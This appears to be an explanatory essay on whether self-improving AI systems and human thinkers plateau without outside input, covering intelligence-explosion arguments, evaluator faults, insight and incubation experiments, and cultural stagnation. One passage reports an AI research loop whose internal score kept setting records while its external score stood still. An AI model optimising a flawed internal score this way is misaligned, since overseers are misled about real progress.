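# Do self-improving AI systems hit plateaus that need outside input? Evidence from machines and from human creativity

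## What a plateau is and what counts as outside input

In recursive self-improvement, each improvement to a system increases its ability to make the next one. The best-known argument that machines could do this is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

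The argument leaves open how much each generation adds to the next. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as the unsolved part. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who named the "proportionality thesis", the assumption that among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

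Another doubt is that a process that improves itself only by thinking may reach points where more thinking stops helping and only something from outside restarts progress. Musser (2022), in *Possibilities Without End and the Secret Value of Miscommunication*, contrasted evolution and human culture, which keep creating, with computer systems that solve their task and then stop. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks up into noise. The machine Good described had outside input through its senses and limbs, an instructor who taught it much as one teaches a child, and new equipment it could acquire. Good also expected its design to rest on "speculation, theory, and experiment". The doubt therefore applies to the idea that thinking alone would be enough,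 which is a stronger claim than Good made.

It applies to people as well. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how much a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, would know by now if they had deliberated undisturbed for millennia without collecting observations. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *a strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* gives a reason for optimism, which is that a mind that comes to understand far more than the minds around it must have generated that understanding, because it cannot have copied it from them. This argument excludes other minds as the main source of the understanding, but not the world, since a mind can find new things by looking.

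### The loop and its boundary

A scientist thinks of an explanation, tests it, keeps it if it beats the old one, and starts again. A research team follows the same cycle, though one person may supply most of the ideas and another most of the objections. So does a self-improving program when it generates a change to its own code, scores the changed version on a test, and keeps the better of the two. The part of the cycle that produces proposals is called the generator, and the part that judges them and selects which to keep is called the evaluator.

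Either the generator or the evaluator can hold the process back by itself. Schaul points out that even if feedback never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the learner may never find the better one. Producing the best idea also doesn't help if the evaluator rejects it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes both parts in its definition of self-improvement: a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where "better" means better according to some evaluator.

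What counts as outside input depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, so a claim that a system needed help means little unless it specifies that boundary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can involve people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, not just one AI rewriting itself. An engineer's suggestion is outside input to the program she works on, but not to the laboratory that includes them both.

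### What a plateau is

A plateau is a period when a stated measure of progress stops rising even though effort continues and the measure could still rise. Several other things look much the same on a graph.

Growth that slows but continues is not a plateau. Yudkowsky's pessimistic scenario, the "intelligence fizzle", shows the difference. Suppose that *w* units of work produce performance equal to the natural logarithm of *w*. A system that puts in 1,000 units reaches 6.91. If it adds that performance to its next round of work, it reaches log(1,006.91), a gain of less than 0.01, and later rounds add almost nothing. The system plateaus because it has only its own gains to reinvest, and more computing power from elsewhere would raise its performance further. Doubling the work to 2,000 units gives 7.60, and every further doubling adds the same 0.69. Someone who can keep doubling the work therefore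 keeps improving, although each gain takes twice as much extra work as the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI research, includes a similar cause of slowing called "frontier hardness", in which direct work on improvement becomes less productive as capability advances.

A score can also stop rising because it has reached the test's maximum. A pupil who gets full marks every week may still be learning. Psychologists have argued about flat stretches in training for well over a century. Wayne Gray's review *Plateaus and Asymptotes* separates plateaus, which are spurious limits, from asymptotes, which are real ones, partly because they are overcome in different ways. The rehabilitation study *To learn or not to learn?* had to make this distinction in practice. Among 2,876 episodes of home practice without measurable learning, it classed 279,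 or 9.7%, as ceiling effects because the patient had passed the 95th percentile for the task in at least a fifth of the sessions. The threshold is based on other patients' scores, so it would miss a patient who had reached his own physical limit at a lower score.

When the measure is part of a simulation, researchers can remove its ceiling and run the simulation again. Gabora and Tseng (2017) simulated a society of agents that invent and imitate, and found that letting successful inventors invent more raised the quality of the society's output only for a while. They suspected that the outputs had reached the best the simulation allowed, so they let agents chain simple outputs into arbitrarily complex ones so that a better output was always possible.

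A noisy measure will show flat stretches by chance, so a definition of a plateau has to state how long a stretch must last to count. In the study *Personalized practice dosages may improve motor learning in older adults*, a program fitted a straight line to each person's latest 12 trials after every new one, with gross outliers removed, and used the slopes to find that person's plateau. Averaging over many people is a riskier way to reduce noise because it can also smooth away the plateaus. Destefano and Gray found that the average curve of nine players matched the progress of none of them. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017) reanalyzed two classic studies and found individuals whose performance went flat or fell before it leapt. The paper treats such periods as places to look for the invention of a new method, so a flat curve can hide work that will soon improve performance.

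According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), most autonomous self-improvement loops level off rapidly. Its example is Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, with gains that stop after a few rounds. A score can also level off because it is close to its maximum, so a levelling curve alone is not enough to establish a plateau.

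### Outside input and the starting endowment

Outside input is anything a process receives after it starts that it did not produce itself. Most of it falls under four heads:

- observations, such as a measurement or the result of an experiment;
- verdicts on something the process proposed, such as a referee's rejection or a score from someone else's test;
- ideas, or people who bring them;
- resources, such as money, equipment or computing power beyond the original grant.

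A hint helps a generator that has stopped producing new ideas, a verdict helps an evaluator that makes wrong judgments, and extra resources only let both run for longer.

A process is closed if it receives none of these inputs after it starts, apart from time and computing power. Schaul's definition is stricter. His closed system has no inputs or outputs, and an outside observer scores the learner's performance but cannot pass the score back in. The learner must rely on internal proxies for what the observer wants, and Schaul warns that this feedback can correct the learner's behaviour but not errors in the feedback itself. No living person is closed in this sense. Researchers can withhold hints, colleagues or new data about a problem, but participants still take in other information from the world.

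A process's starting endowment is whatever it has when it starts: rules, data, concepts, perhaps an exact checker. Schaul's example is a system that aims to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It contains a program that verifies proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a growing list of lemmas that it formulates itself. Each verdict from the verifier follows from the submitted proof and the rules of proof, which were there from the beginning, so even a steady supply of new verdicts isn't outside input. The result of a laboratory experiment is outside input because it depends on how the world is.

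The distinction is also practical, because every process starts with something. If starting rules counted as outside input, no process would be closed and the question would be trivial. Rules that were present throughout a plateau also cannot be the new input that ended it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind built in 2017, used no human games, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts, but it did have the rules of Go, which determined who had won each game. Endowments can be far larger. A language model begins with a large share of what people have written, and a scientist begins with twenty years of schooling, so a long run of unaided progress may partly consist of working through what others put in.

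An independent checker is an evaluator whose results do not depend on the beliefs of the system it evaluates. Proof verifiers and experiments are both examples. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which argues for formal limits on closed processes, calls a loop "epistemically closed" to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models with no independent signal of correctness. On that view, removing people from a loop does not by itself close it, because an independent checker can still evaluate its outputs.

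### Three claims and a nine-position example

People who say a stuck process needs outside input may mean any of several things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

- *Necessity*: the process cannot leave some plateaus, however long it works, until something arrives from outside.
- *Shortening*: the process would have left anyway, and outside input brings the date forward.
- *No difference*: the process leaves at the same time with or without outside input.

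All three can be true of different plateaus, as a small example shows. Nine positions lie in a row, each with a height, and a climber tries to get as high as it can.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True height | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Height according to a faulty evaluator | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |

The climber starts at position 1, can look one step to either side, and moves only if the new position is higher. It goes from height 1 to 3 to 5 and stops at position 3, because the neighbouring heights are 3 and 4. Checking those two neighbours again will not help it move higher. Position 3 is a local peak, a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists further away.

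A climber that can jump four positions as well as step one can go from position 3 to position 7, at height 7, and then step to position 8, at height 9. It does this without outside information, because the longer jump was part of its endowment. Redrawing the map so that positions 3 and 7 are side by side would also work, because the climber could then move between them in a single step. A process's representation, meaning the vocabulary or format used to state its problems, determines what a small change can reach. A hint to try position 7 makes no difference to the jumping climber, which would go there anyway.

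A different climber shows how a hint can shorten a plateau. It takes single steps but, whenever it is stuck, tries one of the nine positions at random. Three positions have heights above 5, so it needs three tries on average to escape, and a hint that names position 7 cuts this to one. If the row had nine million positions, still with only three above height 5, the average would be three million tries. In principle the hint would still only shorten the plateau, but a climber with time for a thousand tries would have about one chance in 3,000 of escaping without it, so the hint would be practically necessary. A claim that outside input is necessary should therefore state how many tries the system has.

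The faulty evaluator, which reads position 8 as 0, is a harder case. The jumping climber reaches position 7, compares its height of 7 with the supposed 0 next door, and stays. Longer jumps and random tries do not help, because 7 is the highest reading the climber finds even if it inspects all nine positions. Measuring again with the same evaluator gives 0 again, because the error is not random and so does not average out. Even a hint to try position 8 fails, because the climber checks the hint with its evaluator and rejects it. Only an independent measurement of position 8 gets it to 9. A second, sound gauge fitted before the start would also have worked, but as part of the endowment, so "necessary" always means necessary for a process with a given endowment. Chen and colleagues describe a current AI research loop that had both an internal and an external score. It could therefore detect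 that the internal score was setting records while the external one stood still, and it then stopped relying on the internal one.

### What evidence would decide

Nobody has the table of true heights for a real plateau, so researchers have to choose between the claims by changing the input while holding effort equal. They can take processes stuck at the same point, give input to half of them, and let the rest continue with the same hours, staff or computing power. They can also cut off input to processes that are advancing. Before-and-after stories are weak evidence because a new colleague adds labor as well as ideas, and a hint interrupts the work as well as adding information. Giving the comparison group as much irrelevant material helps to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the interruption. The input also has to suit the fault. If researchers gave hints to the climber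 with the faulty evaluator, they would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that outside input was useless.

Researchers could also reduce the outside input gradually. Chen and colleagues list finding the smallest rate of outside signal that keeps improvement going among the open problems of AI self-improvement.

If both groups start to climb again together, the input made no difference. If the unaided group catches up later, the input shortened the plateau. If the unaided group is still stuck when the study ends, either the input was necessary or the study was too short, and there are good reasons to suspect the study was too short. Kellogg Insight (2016) reports an experiment in which people working on a creative task predicted that they would produce about six more ideas and then produced ten, so people can feel they have run out of ideas well before they have. *Different delayed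 consequences of attaining a plateau phase* (Lowenscuss-Erlich, Karni and colleagues, 2024) describes how performance on a newly practised skill levels off within a session and may improve further after a long delay; its own experiments used intervals of 24 to 48 hours. A study that stopped at the end of the first session could have mistaken a temporary plateau for a permanent one.

The claim that outside input is necessary is especially hard to prove. If a system escapes a plateau unaided even once, input was not necessary for that plateau and that endowment, but a long wait without an escape does not show that it was. In the example of the misread position, we could prove necessity by inspecting the whole row, because no search, however long, could produce a reading above 7. Researchers can rarely inspect a research problem this way. A good case for necessity therefore needs an identified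 fault, an input that repairs it when equal effort and other inputs do not, and a comparison group observed for much longer than such escapes usually take.

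## From 1908: how individuals get stuck on a problem and get free

In *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he repeatedly got stuck and unstuck in his early work on what he called Fuchsian functions. The values of these functions repeat under certain transformations of the plane, much as a sine wave repeats when shifted sideways. He thought psychologists should study mathematical creation because in it the mind "seems to take least from the outside world". A mathematician at a desk comes about as close as a person can to working without outside input.

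For fifteen days Poincaré tried to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had shown that a class of them did exist. Later he went on a geological excursion and forgot about his work. As he stepped onto a bus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Another idea came on a clifftop walk at the seaside, where he had gone in disgust after failing to solve some questions in arithmetic. He mentioned no hint from anyone in any of these episodes. He suspected that his unconscious mind kept trying approaches in the background and that one became conscious when it seemed aesthetically right, according to Nautilus' *There Is No Such Thing as Unconscious Thought*, which disputes this explanation.

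The English social psychologist Graham Wallas, in *The Art of Thought* (1926), divided this kind of story into four stages. In preparation, the thinker investigates the problem from every side. In incubation, he does not consciously think about it. In illumination, the "happy idea" arrives, and in verification, he checks it. *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026) describes the four stages as still circulating as a foundational model of creativity.

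Such recollections are weak evidence about what ends an impasse, the state of having run out of ideas for an unsolved problem. Poincaré was writing more than twenty-five years after the events. People remember the walk on which the answer came but have little reason to remember the walks on which it didn't, and we can't know whether Poincaré would have found his answer had he stayed at his desk. The feeling of insight can also distort judgment. *The Aha! Glow* (2026) reanalyzed the diaries of professional writers and physicists. The writers' average creativity rating for their ideas from "Aha!" moments fell from 5.07 to 4.59 after six months, while the rating for their other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33. The physicists' ratings of their "Aha!" ideas rose from 3.98 to 4.45. This gives some reason to trust a mathematician who reports that his sudden idea was right, since he can check it, but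 he has no comparable way to check where the idea came from.

### How earlier success gets people stuck

In the 1930s psychologists began to produce impasses on purpose. The German psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to mount candles on a door using objects that included tacks and small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People found this harder when the boxes were full of other things than when they were empty. Duncker called the tendency to see an object only in its usual role "functional fixedness". People could see everything they needed, so missing information did not cause the impasse.

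Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a method can have the same effect as an object. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three unmarked jars. In an example from Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it once into A and twice into C, which leaves 100 units in B. The same rule, B − A − 2C, solves several more problems before the problems change.

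| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Many people keep using the long rule on the jars in the middle row, although one subtraction would work. The long rule fails on the jars in the last row, and some people do not find the short one. Psychologists call this persistence with a practiced method a mental set, or *Einstellung*.

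How often the habit of using the long rule stops people from solving a problem depends on how much they have practiced it. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems that required the long rule. The students then tried two problems solvable with either rule, then one solvable only with the short rule.

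| Practice problems | Used the short rule on both of the next two problems | Solved the problem where the long rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups were small, so the individual percentages are rough. But a single practice problem made most students overlook the shortcut, while only the groups given 20 or 40 practice problems had much trouble when the long rule failed. Luchins had believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference.

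The two kinds of problem differ in the feedback they give. When the target is 20, the long rule gives a correct answer, so the solver has no reason to look further. When the target is 25, the solver can calculate that the rule gives 42. Arithmetic is part of the starting endowment, so most of these students got free without outside input. The failure also had a lasting effect. More than half of the students used the short rule on both of the next two problems, while fewer than a third had used it before the failure.

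Deliberate attempts to prevent or weaken the set had less success. A later paper on Luchins's experiment, quoted by Psychology Software Tools, describes most of them as quite ineffective. However, *Einstellung defused* reports two experiments in which handling real jars at a sink weakened the set. Participants received no hint, but they could observe the water and the jars, which a written problem does not allow.

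### Getting free by changing the representation

A more thorough search will not help if the solver's picture of the problem contains no route to the answer. In 1992, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed a theory that starts from this point. On his account, the first reading of a problem brings the wrong knowledge to mind, the solver runs out of options and reaches an impasse, and the impasse ends when the solver represents the problem differently. In the nine-position example, this corresponds to redrawing the map so that a distant peak becomes a neighbor.

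Günther Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) specified two such changes and tested them with false equations that people had to correct by moving one matchstick. One change is to relax a constraint that the solver imposed without noticing. Most people assume that only the numbers may change, but III = III + III becomes true when one stick of the plus sign is moved to make a second equals sign, giving III = III = III. The other change is to split a chunk, something the solver perceives as a single unit. In XI = III + III, moving one of the two sticks in the X turns it into a V, giving VI = III + III. People had more difficulty with equations that required these changes than with those that required only moving a stick from one numeral to another. This result matters because Knoblich and colleagues predicted in advance which problems would be hard, whereas anyone can say after a success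 that the solver "saw the problem differently".

A riddle in Ross and Arfini's *Impasse-driven problem solving* (2024) shows a constraint of the same kind. Mice chew through the old cord for hanging a heavy painting, yet the painting does not move. Solvers assume that the painting is hanging on the wall, but it could be standing on the floor. Of 125 people who had 60 seconds to explain the riddle, 69% reported an impasse, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research reveals the hidden benefits of hitting a mental wall*. Ross and Arfini ran four experiments with 856 people in total to try to resolve a paradox in this research. Psychologists treat an impasse as a necessary step towards insight, yet people who reach one seem far less likely to solve the problem.

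A solver who changes how he represents the problem can get unstuck using only what he already knows. But the theory doesn't specify how long this change will take or whether an outside event might trigger it.

### Hints from outside

Norman Maier tested that possibility in 1931. He asked people to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to attach a weight to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a string as if by accident so that it swung. This made them more likely to find the pendulum solution, but they did not connect the swinging string with their idea. If people can use a hint without knowing it, they will report less help than they received, and Poincaré could have received hints even though he mentioned none.

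Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) showed that people can have the information they need to solve a problem and still not use it. They used Duncker's problem about a doctor who must destroy a tumor with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path, and a weaker ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Participants first read a story about a general who could not send his whole army down one mined road, so he divided it among several roads that met at the fortress. Only a minority applied the story to the tumor unprompted, but most people found the solution when the experimenters suggested that the story might help. The suggestion contained nothing about rays or tumors, so this outside input only directed people to information they already had.

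Colleen Seifert and colleagues proposed in the mid-1990s that getting stuck prepares a person to notice such links. Under their hypothesis, called opportunistic assimilation, failure leaves a memory trace that marks the problem as unsolved, and later encountering a relevant object or word brings the problem back to mind. A hint should therefore work better after a person gets stuck than before.

Jarrod Moss and colleagues (2011) tested this with remote associates, puzzles in which one word links three others (for *manners*, *round* and *tennis*, the answer is *table*). They interrupted people before an impasse, at the moment of impasse, or after they had kept working for a while though stuck. During the interruption, people judged whether strings of letters were real words, and the answers to half of their unfinished puzzles appeared among the strings. People later solved the largest share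 of the remaining puzzles when they had been interrupted at the moment of impasse. Those interrupted earlier seem not to have explored the problem enough to use the hint, and those interrupted later seem to have become more attached to the wrong ideas.

The hint also has to be close to the answer. People solved more puzzles when Steven Smith and colleagues (2012) showed them the solution word itself three seconds before they returned to a puzzle. A closely related word, such as *flake* when the answer was *snow*, made no difference unless the experimenters had told participants to use such words as hints. This counts against the idea that chance encounters readily free people who are stuck. Shaw (2022) objects in *Diversity in Mathematical Insight Experiences in the Wild* that participants had first worked on each puzzle for only ten seconds, which is probably too short to reach an impasse.

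Shaw therefore studied people in ordinary life. She gave students six minutes to make a true equation from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5, a plus sign and an equals sign, using each exactly once. The answer is 3² = 4 + 5, which requires thinking to write the 2 as an exponent. She sent those who failed home and asked them to live as normal and report at once if the solution occurred to them within three days. In the first study 87 of 166 students, or 52%, solved it, and in the second 70 of 147, or 48%.

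Some of them described a cue. One student heard floormates at a whiteboard talk about squaring both sides of an equation, and another looked up at a mural that contained Einstein's E = mc². One thought of Pythagoras's theorem while staring at the corner of a desk. In the first study, which did not ask about cues, 4 of the 87 solvers mentioned one. In the second, which did ask, 21 of the 70 said that something around them had helped (30%, although the paper gives 24%). Being asked may have led some students to credit a cue that played no part, while others may have missed a real one, as Maier's participants did.

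### What a break does

A break gives the solver no information about the problem, so it should be a good test of whether people can get unstuck without outside input. *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment by Silveira in which people had to join four three-link chains into one closed necklace. In the usual version, opening a link costs 2 cents, closing one costs 3, and the budget is 15. The obvious plan is to open and close one link on each chain, which costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely (6 cents) and use its three links to join the other three chains (9 cents). The experimenter interrupted participants thirteen minutes after they reached an impasse. Some resumed almost immediately, while others returned four hours later to the same sheet of paper. The four-hour break raised the solution rate.

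Taking a break from a problem helps modestly on average. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined 117 studies and found that a break improved performance by 0.32 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who took a break would outperform one who did not about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if breaks had no effect. The benefit was about twice as large, 0.65, in tasks that require many different ideas, and smaller in puzzles with a single answer. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled 52 studies and found a similar average benefit of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53.

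Individual studies often find no effect from a break. In two studies reported in *Creative Problem-Solving in Mathematics* (Shaw, 2020), some of the students working on the exponent puzzle took a two-and-a-half-minute break halfway through. The break did not affect how many solved it in the laboratory in either study. In the first, students who had worked without a break were more likely to solve the puzzle later at home than those who had taken an easy break, but the second study did not reproduce this. With groups as small as hers, a study would often fail to detect an effect as small as the average one, so Shaw's results do not contradict the meta-analyses. They do make it unlikely that a short break reliably frees people who are stuck.

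Psychologists also disagree about why breaks sometimes help. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, weighs three explanations: unconscious work on the problem, occasional conscious thoughts about it during the break, and forgetting wrong ideas. He favors unconscious work, partly because breaks can help even when they come straight after the instructions, before the person has any wrong ideas to forget. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* (2026) likewise describes incubation as a hidden, goal-directed search.

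Smith and Beda (2019), in *Old Problems in New Contexts*, found evidence that forgetting helps people get unstuck. They gave people misleading clues that became associated with the setting in which each problem appeared. People solved more of the remaining problems after a delay, and still more if the problems reappeared in a new setting. The new setting helped because it had fewer reminders of the wrong answer, though it gave no clue to the right one. A change of surroundings can therefore be mistaken for useful outside information.

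### Stopping before the ideas run out

The people mentioned earlier who expected about six more ideas and then produced ten took part in one of the seven studies of this misjudgment in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015). Participants worked on a task for a few minutes, predicted how much more they would produce in a second period of the same length, and then carried on. The averages from five of the tasks are below.

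| Task | First period | Predicted for the second | Produced in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for Thanksgiving food and drink | 21.8 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 12.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Words made from seven letters | 29.7 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Remote associates | 9.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Arithmetic problems | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

People correctly expected to have fewer ideas in the second period of the creative tasks, but they overestimated the drop. In arithmetic, where a person can track progress step by step, their predictions were about right. The quality of the ideas did not fall, and outside judges rated the later Thanksgiving ideas as slightly more original than the early ones, 1.88 against 1.76 on a three-point scale. In another experiment, people were less willing to pay for extra time because the task was difficult, and they earned less as a result.

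In eight further studies, *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) found that people expected their creativity to decline during a session, when on average it stayed level or rose. This may be partly because people mistake having fewer ideas for having worse ones, as *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* suggests. The belief may also do harm. In a 15-minute comedy-writing task described in Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming*, those who most expected their jokes to get worse wrote fewer and less funny jokes. But this is a correlation, and some of them may have judged their own ability correctly.

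These studies do not show that persistence ends an impasse. The remote-associates task offered 50 puzzles, more than anyone could finish, so people may have scored their later points on puzzles they had not yet tried. Kellogg Insight also cautions that the results may not extend to work lasting hours, days or weeks. Still, a researcher who gives a hint as soon as a participant says they are out of ideas may be giving it to someone who could still think of several more.

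### How often a cue is necessary

Shaw's two studies come closest to an estimate. Of the 313 students who had failed in the laboratory and completed the follow-up, 157 found the answer within three days, and 25 of those credited a cue. Even in the study where Shaw asked about cues directly, seven in ten solvers named none. So most of the students who solved this puzzle after first failing did so without a cue that they noticed. The students who did name one might have succeeded later without it. The 156 who had not solved the puzzle after three days may have needed a cue or only more time, and Shaw did not give the hint to a comparison group.

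The hint experiments have a similar gap. Maier, Gick and Holyoak, and Moss and colleagues all showed that the right cue raises the number of solutions within a session. But some people solve the same problems unaided, and none of these experiments gave an unaided group enough time to show that the rest needed the cue. The evidence best supports the view that a cue usually shortens the time people take to solve a laboratory puzzle, but it can't show how often a cue is necessary.

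That conclusion may not carry over to research. These puzzles take minutes, and the experimenter knows the answer and has chosen a problem that participants can solve with what they already know. A student who thinks of 3² = 4 + 5 can also check it immediately. A scientist may lack a fact that nobody has yet observed, and neither a rest nor a new way of representing the problem would supply it.

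## From 1944: schools and isolated societies that stop advancing

Whole schools of art and thought can stall too. In *Configurations of culture growth*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1944) traced the leading figures in philosophy, science, sculpture, painting, literature and music across many civilizations, and found that they came in clusters. For example, Aeschylus, Sophocles and Euripides all wrote in Athens within a single century, and no later Greek tragedian has matched their standing. Kroeber reasoned that inborn talent cannot rise and fall that fast across a whole population, so many equally gifted people must have lived at times when their culture had few ideas and techniques to build on.

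Kroeber argued that a creative burst begins when a culture commits to a pattern, a particular set of aims and techniques. People explore what the pattern allows until the best of them have realized most of it, and their successors can only repeat the results, exaggerate them or start on something else. In terms of the nine-position example, the culture has reached a local peak and needs a different map. Teaching notes from the University of Idaho add that a society with diverse ideals can build a new pattern more easily than a uniform one. But diversity can come from inside a society as well as from abroad, so a culture could use up a pattern and still recover without outside input. The notes also call the decline inevitable, but Kroeber found no law that a culture must decline permanently after it has flourished.

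His claim is hard to test because he chose his cases knowing how they ended. Nobody measured how much room tragedy had left to develop when Sophocles and Euripides died, in about 406 BC. A historian who concludes that the pattern had run out because good tragedies stopped appearing hasn't explained why they stopped.

Starting from a golden age also makes a later decline likely. Suppose a country has an average of three notable composers per generation, and the number varies purely by luck (a Poisson distribution). About one generation in 84 will have eight or more. The generation after it will again have three on average, so a historian who starts from the golden age will usually find a decline even though nothing ran out. Luck is a poor explanation for bursts that last several generations, but wars, patrons, trade and much else change over such a period, so the exhaustion of a style need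 not be the cause of the decline. A fair test would require someone to specify what a living style still allows and then wait to see what happens.

### Change from nature and change from within

The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that change in science usually starts with nature. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described "normal science" as puzzle-solving within a paradigm, a shared stock of theories, methods and model solutions. Researchers doing normal science do not aim for surprises, but sometimes a result violates what the paradigm led them to expect. Kuhn called this an anomaly. In 1895, for example, Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays after noticing a coated screen glowing near his covered cathode-ray tube, which no existing theory gave him reason to expect. If enough serious anomalies resist explanation, the field enters a crisis, and researchers may adopt a new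 paradigm.

On this account, a science that stopped observing could keep solving puzzles but would lose the main thing that forces it to change its framework. Observation is not enough by itself, though, because people can fail to take in what they see. Kuhn cited an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some with the wrong color, such as a red six of spades. People confidently identified the trick cards as normal. Even with forty times the exposure they needed for normal cards, they misidentified more than a tenth of the trick cards.

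Not every revolution needs a new observation, either. Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and astronomers had known of the older system's faults for centuries. Copernicus changed the representation. Kuhn also believed that the inventors of new paradigms were usually young or new to their field, though he admitted that nobody had studied this systematically. If he was right, such people would be another kind of outside input.

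The psychologist Colin Martindale argued in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990) that artists replace their own styles without any such push. People get used to what they have seen, so each generation of artists has to be more surprising than the last. Within a style, poets do this by using increasingly dreamlike associations. When they can't make these any more dreamlike, they loosen the rules of the style or adopt a new one. The change lets them surprise readers with less dreamlike associations, and the cycle repeats.

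Martindale tested this on centuries of British and French poetry. He used a computer to count words he associated with dreamlike thought, and separately measured how varied and unpredictable the language was. Unpredictability rose over the long run, while dreamlike content rose and fell in waves that roughly matched changes of style. This is better evidence than Kroeber's because Martindale predicted a particular pattern. But he measured novelty, not quality, and his poets were not a closed group. Baudelaire, for instance, translated Edgar Allan Poe. The waves suggest that boredom can end a style, but they don't show that poets would have found the next one without foreign books.

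### Tasmania and the number of people to learn from

Tasmania was much closer to being a closed society. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans arrived, whereas Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards. Stone tools became somewhat finer over the same period, so the Tasmanians had not simply stopped inventing.

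Henrich, an anthropologist, proposed that isolation left too few people to learn from. In his model, each generation has *N* learners, and all of them copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so the most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α. The results also vary, with a spread β, and now and then a learner surpasses the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the high end. In this distribution the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean, and the mean is about 0.577β above the most common result. By copying the best person, the next generation therefore gains β ln *N*, loses α and recovers 0.577β:

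change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln *N*), where ε ≈ 0.577.

Skill declines when *N* is below exp(α/β − ε). The table takes β as the unit of skill and compares 4,000 learners with 1,000.

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.52 |

Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the required number of learners by about 2.7. Henrich calculated that 800 to 1,000 of the estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact would have been learning a given skill. That is enough learners for the skill in the first row but not the one in the second, so Tasmanians would keep or improve their simple skills and lose the hard ones. The ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Tasmanian tools.

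In this model, outside input helps only by adding more people to copy. An isolated society of a million would keep improving at a steady rate, because the model has no ceiling on skill and no shortage of new ideas. In the model, every learner can also tell perfectly who is best. The model can therefore explain how a small isolated society loses knowledge, but not how a large one could run out of things to discover.

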